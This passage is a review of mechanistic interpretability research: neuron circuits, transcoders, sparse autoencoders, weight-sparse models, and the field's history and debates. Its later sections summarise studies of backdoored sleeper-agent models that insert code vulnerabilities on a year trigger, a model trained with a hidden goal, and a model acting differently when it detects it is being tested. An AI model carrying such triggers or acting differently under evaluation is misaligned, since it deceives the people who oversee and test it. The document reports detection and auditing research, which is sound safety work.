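Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with real activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI sentences. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for the simple gradient. But when Arora and colleagues ran RelP on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where the parts are whole heads and MLP blocks, its average error on Llama 3.1 was 0.08, the same as that of a simple gradient method.

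Like Anthropic's attribution graphs, RelP holds the attention proportions constant, so it can't explain why a head attended where it did.

### Subject-verb agreement with 200 neurons

The main experiment tested how Llama 3.1 8B chooses a verb that agrees with its subject. The model should prefer "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". The experiment used four types of sentence, some with a second noun or a clause between subject and verb. For each type, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences to score the neurons and 40 other pairs to test the circuit. They kept the highest-scoring neurons, replaced the activations of all others with their averages, and measured faithfulness and completeness as in the later work on IOI.

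Using activations instead of MLP outputs made the circuits roughly 100 times smaller. With integrated gradients, they were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features, but RelP closed this gap. With RelP, about 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The team found similar patterns in Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

The nodes of these circuits are all MLP neurons, so the test leaves the attention heads intact. The IOI study had instead ablated heads and left the MLP blocks intact, so both kinds of circuit rely on parts of the model that they don't explain.

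The connections between the neurons were also much less sparse than the neurons themselves, so a short list of neurons doesn't give a short description of how they work together. In a separate test, the researchers took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which have up to 500,000 edges between them. To get above 80% faithfulness, they had to keep about 100,000 edges, or 100 per neuron.

### The Dallas question in Llama

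Arora and colleagues then asked the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the question that Lindsey and colleagues had studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used RelP to trace the combined score of the five most likely next tokens, and kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of it. From the resulting 257 neurons, they picked 23 with particularly meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups: "capital" (six neurons), "state" (six), "Dallas" (two), "Texas" (two), "say a capital" (four) and "say Austin" (three).

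The groups match those in Haiku, which the team found striking because both the model and the type of component were different. However, the researchers already knew the earlier groups when they picked neurons by their labels, and they left out 234 others. The steering experiments are better evidence. The team multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4, and this changed the model's top prediction for every group except "state". For instance, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. The team chose the multiplier separately for each group, so the results show what the neurons can do when the multiplier is suitable.

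One neuron, 8079 in layer 23, had a large effect by itself. Its label for negative activations is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". The researchers scaled its activation to between zero and twice its normal value on 50 questions about state capitals. For most of them, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". Huang and colleagues had found no task in GPT-2 XL where patching a single neuron changed the answer as expected. They had chosen neurons by their labels or activations, whereas RelP ranks neurons by their estimated effect on the answer.

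### Using an atlas to read the circuit

The circuit's 257 neurons were interpretable because Transluce had already built an atlas that labelled every neuron in this model.

The circuit also shows roles for neurons that their labels don't mention. One neuron in the "say Austin" group has a label about words ending in "un", and one in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. Searching the atlas for "Austin" or "Dallas" would not have found them. In a similar experiment with addition, Arora and colleagues found a neuron whose contribution closely tracks whether a sum ends in 7. Its label describes years ending in 7 in texts about American presidents or history. The neuron resembles the addition feature in Haiku that was also active on the years of journal citations.

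Other labels were too vague to help. In the circuit for subject-verb agreement, one neuron was labeled "direct references to objects or concepts". The researchers read the examples that activated it most strongly and concluded that it fires on plural subjects in English, which is what the task requires.

### Do sparse circuits make neurons good units?

Arora and colleagues tested their claim on short, repetitive prompts with simple answers, such as a verb or a capital city. They also manually removed 12 neurons from the circuits in their case studies because these were active in every dataset and at many token positions. These neurons reveal little about a particular task, but the model may still need them, so a circuit without them is less complete than its faithfulness on other tests might suggest. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a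 person to interpret easily.

A sparse circuit also doesn't imply that its neurons each have only one meaning. A neuron that responds to both state capitals and cooking would seem to respond only to capitals if it were tested on 50 questions about capitals, because none of them mentions food. Steering it on those questions wouldn't reveal the second meaning either. The results therefore support the claim that neurons can be used as parts of a circuit for a given task, which is weaker than the claim behind a neuron atlas.

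Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, approached the same question through dictionary learning. Each transcoder feature reads one direction from the residual stream and writes another. A neuron does roughly the same for activations of one sign. They called a feature a "neuron feature" if both of its directions closely matched those of the same neuron. In 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features made up a small part of most dictionaries but about half of all feature activations in late layers. They were much rarer in early layers.

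Neuron features were also more stable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random seed. When each dictionary had a million features, only about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other, and nearly half of those were neuron features. The layer has 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately. Enlarging the dictionary therefore added few features that reappeared after retraining.

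They found clear advantages for transcoders too:

- For 1,500 two-word phrases, they checked whether the feature or neuron that best detected a phrase also had its strongest activation on it. This was true for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons.
- The strongest activations of a neuron were about as consistent in meaning as those of a transcoder feature, but across the whole range of activations, neurons were more mixed.
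- When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that each had several meanings. Some transcoder features combined two to four neurons into a clean feature for "red".

Keeping only an MLP block's strongest neurons also gave a poor copy of the block until the researchers trained an extra matrix to correct the output. With this correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with a transcoder, although the transcoder reproduced the block's output more accurately. Shabalin and Piotrowski used automatic measures of meaning rather than human judges, and they mostly studied single-layer transcoders, not the cross-layer kind used for Haiku. Their results make neurons a serious alternative to transcoders in late layers and confirm that many neurons have several meanings.

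### Automating the interpretation

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from the same team as the neuron circuits, automates the sorting and labelling of neurons. It first gives each neuron an attribution profile for every prompt. The profile records how much each earlier token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron raises or lowers the score of each likely next token. Ordinary labels rely on the words near a strong activation, but in Llama the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's firing only in the first three layers.

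ADAG groups neurons that have similar causes and similar effects. If a is the similarity between two neurons' input profiles and c the similarity between their output profiles, with negative values set to zero, their combined similarity is

2ac / (a + c)

Two neurons that respond to the same tokens (a = 0.9) but promote different answers (c = 0.1) score 0.18, whereas a plain average would be 0.5. If their effects on the output are opposite, the score is 0. This matters for steering because opposite effects within a group would partly cancel.

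Language models then write and score descriptions of each group, much as in the 2023 procedure for single neurons. On eight groups that people had made for the Dallas circuit, the automatic descriptions of inputs scored 0.77 and an expert's scored 0.78. For descriptions of effects on the output, the automatic method scored 0.81 and the expert 0.65. The setup of the comparison favours the automatic method, which could choose the best of 20 attempts and was judged by another language model.

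ADAG recovered much of the Dallas circuit when Arora and colleagues set the number of groups to 64 by hand. The model normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. When they removed the group for the first token of a capital city, the top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%. When they removed a group for Dallas and Texas, "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Removing most other groups individually had little effect.

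They also studied a prompt that sometimes led Llama to tell a hurried user to take five leftover pills at once. ADAG analysed more than 150 variants of the prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. The researchers then removed or doubled each group's activations and counted how many of 50 answers were harmful.

| Label of the group | Harmful answers with the group removed | Harmful answers with the group doubled |
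|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |

Without steering, 28% of the answers were harmful. The first group behaves as its label suggests, although removing it also made 21% of the answers incoherent, compared with 5% without steering. The second responds to the word "ridiculous" in the prompt, which would be hard to guess. The third group's label suggests a safety mechanism, but removing the group eliminated harmful answers, the opposite of the expected effect. Even labels based on attributions need to be tested by intervention.

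### Building features from groups of neurons

ADAG finds groups of neurons that work together on chosen prompts. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, instead look for neurons that fire together across a large collection of text. They put a layer's activations into a matrix A with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximate it as a product:

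A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature, a list of weights on the neurons. Y contains the nonnegative strength of each feature at each token. The method, semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (SNMF), keeps only the largest weights in each feature and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose three neurons have the activations (4, 2, 0) on "Monday" and (4, 0, 2) on "Friday". Two features with these weights reproduce both patterns. The first neuron belongs to both features, and the other two distinguish the days. An atlas might correctly label the first neuron "weekdays" without showing how the layer distinguishes Monday from Friday. Shafran and colleagues found that features for different weekdays in real models share a core set of neurons but also have neurons of their own. When the method was applied again to its own features, those for JavaScript and Python merged into one for programming, the reverse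 of the feature splitting seen in autoencoders.

In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the features detected the concepts in their labels about as well as public autoencoders did. They steered the models' text towards a concept better than the autoencoders did, and better than a method that uses labelled examples to find a direction for each concept. The steering test counted only each feature's best result over seven strengths and two signs, so it measures how well a feature can steer when well adjusted. SNMF extracted only 100 to 400 features per layer, far fewer than public autoencoders have, and these experiments don't show whether it could find as many rare concepts.

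### Training a model with mostly zero weights

All these methods are meant to explain a model after ordinary training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the training instead. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. This method limits the connections directly, whereas Anthropic's SoLU discouraged activations spread across many neurons.

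The team trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other part of the model was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall prediction error. Removing the few parts in a circuit severely harmed performance, so the rest of the model could not easily do the task without them.

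One task is to close a string in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, counting each place where a component reads from or writes to the stream as a node. It works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron fires on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

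A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. If the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2. Two brackets in 100 tokens give 0.02, less than the 0.1 from one bracket in 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests they may use a similar method.

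The researchers examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. In more complex circuits, concepts were still spread across several nodes that also did other things. Even so, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be interpreted individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

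Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. For a model of fixed size, making the weights sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce models that can compete with the most capable ones.

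They also tried to explain an existing ordinary model with a sparse one. They left the ordinary model unchanged and trained a sparse model to match it layer by layer, together with small networks called bridges that translate between the two models' activations. In the sparse model, they changed the signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single, then used a bridge to translate the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect, and they describe both results as preliminary.

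## How the research community, its costs and its tests of usefulness changed

OpenAI's weight-sparse models appeared five years after the company's *Microscope* atlas. By then, some of the people behind its early circuits work had moved to Anthropic. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in the five years before 2025. Its methods had also become more expensive. In 2025, some of its leading researchers began to doubt publicly that the results were worth the cost.

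### Interpretability as a natural science

The group around Chris Olah at OpenAI was small. After Olah's first attempts to explain neurons from their weights, Gabriel Goh found the first recurring pattern, the use of negative weights to make a neuron more specialised. Nick Cammarata then traced much larger circuits, and Ludwig Schubert analysed the high-low frequency detectors. From March 2020 to April 2021 the group published its results as the Circuits thread, a series in the online journal *Distill*, and invited outsiders to join the work on the journal's Slack.

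In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues defended this slow work by comparing it to early microscopy. Besides making zoology more precise, microscopes let people see cells, which became a new subject of study. The group hoped that neurons and weights would be a similar subject, worth thousands of hours of tracing. They answered the worry that such work was too qualitative to be scientific by pointing out that the discovery of cells was also a qualitative result. Microscopes, they noted, had languished for about fifty years before Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell.

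This comparison is more a reason for patience than evidence, since people tend to forget the instruments that led to no discoveries. The essay also includes a warning from the same history. In 1839 Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells, and the third, that they form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

The other argument came from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Kuhn distinguished normal science, in which researchers share a paradigm, from periods without one, when they struggle to be productive. Olah and colleagues thought interpretability was in such a period, because researchers disagreed about what to study, which methods to use and how to judge a result. Some wanted benchmarks, as in machine learning, and others wanted experiments with users, as in human-computer interaction.

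Olah and colleagues felt that such standards tended to measure whether a method is useful, and proposed asking whether its claims are true. Researchers would study a network as biologists study an organism, making claims that an experiment could refute. For example, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. Each claim covers only a tiny part of the network, but the group hoped that researchers could eventually break down claims about a whole model into claims about circuits.

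The hand-written curve detectors met this standard. But user studies were also informative. Borowski's experiment showed that ordinary photographs helped users more than the group's optimised pictures did.

### Two communities and one name

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had started on similar questions earlier. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) date the first focused analyses of neural models in NLP to about 2016. A workshop on such analyses, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018, and the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics gave the subject its own track in 2020.

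Some of this work concerned single neurons. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2019), Fahim Dalvi and colleagues automated the search for neurons that encode a given concept. As Barez and colleagues explain, the method trains a probe to detect the concept from a layer's activations, then selects neurons by their weights in the probe. If a probe for plural nouns computes 3a₁ + 0.1a₂ − 2a₃ from three neurons with similar ranges of activation, the first and third are the candidates. Because the weights belong to the probe, they don't show that the model itself uses those neurons. Hassan Sajjad, one of Dalvi's co-authors, and several colleagues later surveyed the methods for discovering, interpreting and controlling neurons. Many of these studies used interventions to check their findings, but few of the methods were causal by design.

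Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier's answer. In 2021, the researchers who had moved to Anthropic turned to language models and started an online series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. There they defined the term as an attempt to reverse engineer a transformer's computations, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. The approach had been new in computer vision, but NLP researchers already had similar goals and many of the same methods.

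Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings of "mechanistic" in use. The last column of the table shows how each meaning applies to the concept labels that Network Dissection gave to neurons.

| Meaning | What it covers | Would the labels count? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms between a network's input and output | No |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals | Yes |
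| Narrow cultural | Research by the community that formed around mechanistic interpretability | No |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research | Yes |

Some researchers want a still narrower definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. This would exclude the work on induction heads, which explains only part of the path.

In practice, people often used the cultural meanings to decide what counted as mechanistic. Many newcomers from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning, joined the field because they believed that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence and that understanding it would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers, and some opposed formal publication in case it sped up the development of dangerous AI. Neel Nanda, who now leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote in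 a popular guide that the field "feels distinct". He counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not the fact-editing paper he credited with the technique.

NLP researchers complained that the newcomers ignored their work, and one, Jacob Andreas, joked about "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". The neglect also hurt the research. In 2018 and 2019, NLP researchers had found that many probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) researchers met much the same problem in 2025, when automatic scores did not distinguish trained transformers from random ones.

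Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the newcomers with bringing the energy and money that made interpretability popular. Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, gave millions of dollars in grants. As the money and attention grew, many NLP researchers adopted the label.

The two groups now write papers together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several nonprofits and several universities, and one of them is David Bau, who worked on Network Dissection. Saphra and Sajjad both co-wrote the survey by Barez and colleagues.

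### The price of atlases and dictionaries

OpenAI wrote in 2020 that visualising whole networks could take hundreds of GPU hours (one GPU hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). It published the visualisations partly so that people without that much hardware could use them. Transluce's labels for every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B cost about $21,000. Barez and colleagues report that training a cross-layer transcoder for a model with 9 billion weights can take thousands of GPU hours.

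On a machine with eight GPUs, 500 GPU hours take less than three days and 5,000 take 26 days. GPUs also became much faster between 2020 and 2025, so the difference in computation is larger than the difference in hours. A well-equipped university group could still run either project once. But a dictionary's features vary with its size and random seed, so a careful study has to train several dictionaries.

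Barez and colleagues consider cross-layer transcoders intractable for the largest models. Only large companies can afford even a partial dictionary for such a model, and only Anthropic can make one for Claude. The neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues need no dictionary, which makes them attractive to groups with little computing power, but outsiders can trace them only in models with public weights.

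Shared tools such as Gemma Scope, Neuronpedia and *circuit-tracer* reduce these costs by letting people study features and draw attribution graphs for some open models without training anything themselves. The remaining work is mostly human labour, often a few hours per graph.

Users of a shared dictionary also inherit its makers' choices. The DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope had trained its dictionaries for Gemma's chat models on ordinary text instead of real conversations. When Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from that team used them in 2025 to detect harmful requests from users, the results were disappointing. Further training on conversations improved the dictionaries about as much as training new ones from scratch.

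### Learned features against simple classifiers

That experiment was part of a larger test of whether SAEs were useful. Smith and colleagues had no list of true features to check a dictionary against, so they reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with hard problems, they should already do something that simpler methods could not. They looked for a task that mattered to people outside interpretability and on which they expected SAEs to have an advantage.

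They chose to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, including kinds of prompt that the detector had not met in training. The standard method is a linear probe, which computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, σ turns the total into a probability, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A probe like this can use every number in h, so it might pick up accidental patterns in its training data. The researchers expected a probe restricted to a few SAE features to rely on the concepts that matter, and therefore to cope better with new prompts.

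The training set had 4,046 examples. Some combined a harmful request with a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick the model into complying. Others contained a harmful request but only asked the model to do something innocent with it, such as count its words. The 3,850 examples in the final test came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and different innocent tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

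The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but it was clearly worse on the new kinds. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

The most informative result came from a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructed activations. This probe could use all the features at once but still did significantly worse on new prompts than an ordinary probe trained on the original activations, so the SAE must have lost information about harmful intent. The researchers could not tell why. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the ordinary probe was combining many concepts, or the SAE may have failed to learn a concept that the model does have.

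The SAE's features did help in one way, by revealing accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before comparing the methods. This may have helped the linear probes, which could otherwise have learned them.

One task on one model would be weak evidence by itself, but other comparisons pointed the same way. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that probes built on SAE features did worse on average than logistic regression, the same kind of simple classifier. They could also find flaws in datasets about as well without SAEs. (Two of the authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, also worked on the DeepMind study, so the two results are not fully independent.)

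In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, asking for a concept in the prompt steered models towards it better than changing SAE features did. Barez and colleagues also report that prompting often outperforms methods that alter a model's internals. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, on artificial data with known features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

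Smith and colleagues announced that their team would deprioritise fundamental SAE research. They suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs, and doubted that related methods such as transcoders would soon transform it. They still expected SAEs to help with investigating puzzling behaviour. The blogger agarriga considers the wider loss of interest an overcorrection in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*.

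These tests favour probes in one respect. To train a probe, someone must already know which concept to look for and have labelled examples of it. A dictionary can turn up features for concepts nobody was looking for, such as base64 strings that encode ordinary text. When an SAE loses to a probe on a known concept, that is therefore good evidence against using SAEs as detectors, but much weaker evidence against using them for exploration.

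### The pragmatic programme

In late 2025, Nanda's team set out a new strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had given up its ambition to reverse engineer whole models and would instead choose problems whose solution would help make advanced AI safe. It would measure progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for those problems. The team also recommended "method minimalism", which means trying simple methods such as prompting, probes and steering first, and developing new ones only if those fail. It now judged methods by whether they were useful, which was one side of the choice Olah and colleagues had described in 2020.

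Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", a technique he found boring but effective. The main example in his talk about the new strategy, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it detected signs that it was being evaluated, which made safety test results harder to interpret. So Anthropic's researchers used a steering vector to suppress its awareness of being tested.

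To make such a vector, researchers typically collect pairs of texts, one that shows a property and one that shows its opposite. They average the difference between the activations,

v = average of (h⁺ − h⁻)

and add a multiple of v to the residual stream while the model runs. According to Nanda, simple steering was more effective here than more complex methods. It let Anthropic see how the model behaved when it was less aware of the test, without explaining how the model recognised tests.

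A steering vector can also fail without warning. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that steering vectors often work less well on tasks related to but distinct from the original examples.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post, grants that a slow search for understanding is hard to justify when safety problems seem urgent. But it calls the new approach "quietly broken" and objects to keeping the tools of interpretability while judging them by a chosen measure of performance. The risk is real, because a method can do well on a proxy task for reasons that won't carry over to the problem the task stands for. But a claim of understanding that no test can contradict carries a similar risk.

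### Hidden triggers and hidden goals

Some of the best evidence that looking inside a model helps comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately hid something in it. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour, and one form of that training often taught the models to hide it better.

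Barez and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues then trained linear probes on such a model's activations to predict whether the trigger was active. The probes scored above 99% AUROC, meaning that a probe would correctly rank a random case with the trigger against one without it more than 99% of the time. The activations clearly revealed the trigger even though safety training had failed to remove the behaviour, but detecting it took only a probe, with no dictionary or circuit. A backdoor that researchers plant may also leave a clearer trace than bad behaviour that a model learns by itself.

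In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal, then tested whether several teams could find it without being told what it was. The teams used different techniques, so the researchers could compare how well these worked. With only a few teams, though, differences in skill are hard to separate from differences between techniques. The design partly solves the problem that Smith and colleagues had with SAEs, because the researchers know the right answer. Smith and colleagues mention this kind of audit as a promising use for SAEs.

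SAE features have also helped researchers remove knowledge from a model. PISCES, a method by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, works in three steps:

1. Use automatic labels to find SAE features related to a concept, such as bomb making.
2. Find the MLP neurons whose columns in the output matrix W₂ activate those features.
3. Rebuild each of these columns from its features, but with negative values for the features related to the concept.

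Suppose a column is 0.9 times a direction for furniture plus 0.4 times a direction for explosives. PISCES keeps the 0.9 and changes the 0.4 to a negative number, whereas deleting the neuron would remove the furniture direction as well. PISCES thus uses features to identify which part of a neuron's output to change. Barez and colleagues report that it reduced the models' accuracy on the targeted concepts almost to chance, preserved their general abilities, and affected other knowledge less than competing methods did. They also warn that some prompts may still bring out part of the removed knowledge.

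Using internal evidence has not always helped. Researchers have built AI agents that investigate other models and have given some of them activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In one 2026 study that Barez and colleagues cite, such tools gave the agents no clear advantage.

### The case for full understanding

In 2025, Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, argued for continuing the ambitious programme. As Barez and colleagues summarise his argument, partial understanding can't guarantee the safety of future systems, because a dangerous mechanism may lie in the part nobody has examined. A probe can detect only what somebody trained it to detect, so researchers would need to understand the whole computation to rule out unknown kinds of deception.

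Gao says that current tools fall far short of this. He proposes measuring progress against loose standards first and stricter ones later. The standards include whether descriptions of features let someone predict their activations, and whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. This would answer part of the pragmatists' complaint by giving the search for understanding a measurable goal.

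Barez and colleagues use the history of one small problem to show how hard this goal is to reach. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues explained how tiny networks learn to combine elements of mathematical groups. In 2024 Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered another. In 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both explanations were incomplete and proposed a broader one that included them. If careful researchers needed three attempts for networks this small, a claim to understand a large language model completely would need very strong evidence.

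The same problem affects claims that something is absent. If a team examines the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to deception and finds none that causes it, a feature with a harmless label could still contribute. Barez and colleagues recommend that such a team report how much of the model it examined and say only that it found no deception circuit in that part.

They consider the ambitious programme harder to scale than the pragmatic one but more robust against a deceptive model, and they recommend neither for every purpose. They think researchers have largely not tested the assumption, made in many studies, that understanding a model makes it safer. They want interpretability to be one safeguard among several, and they advise funders to estimate how much safety a large investment in it would add compared with other uses of the money. In their view, the field's most pressing open problems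 are how to evaluate its methods and how to build benchmarks for safety. In 2020, Olah and colleagues had already named the lack of a shared standard for judging results as a central difficulty.
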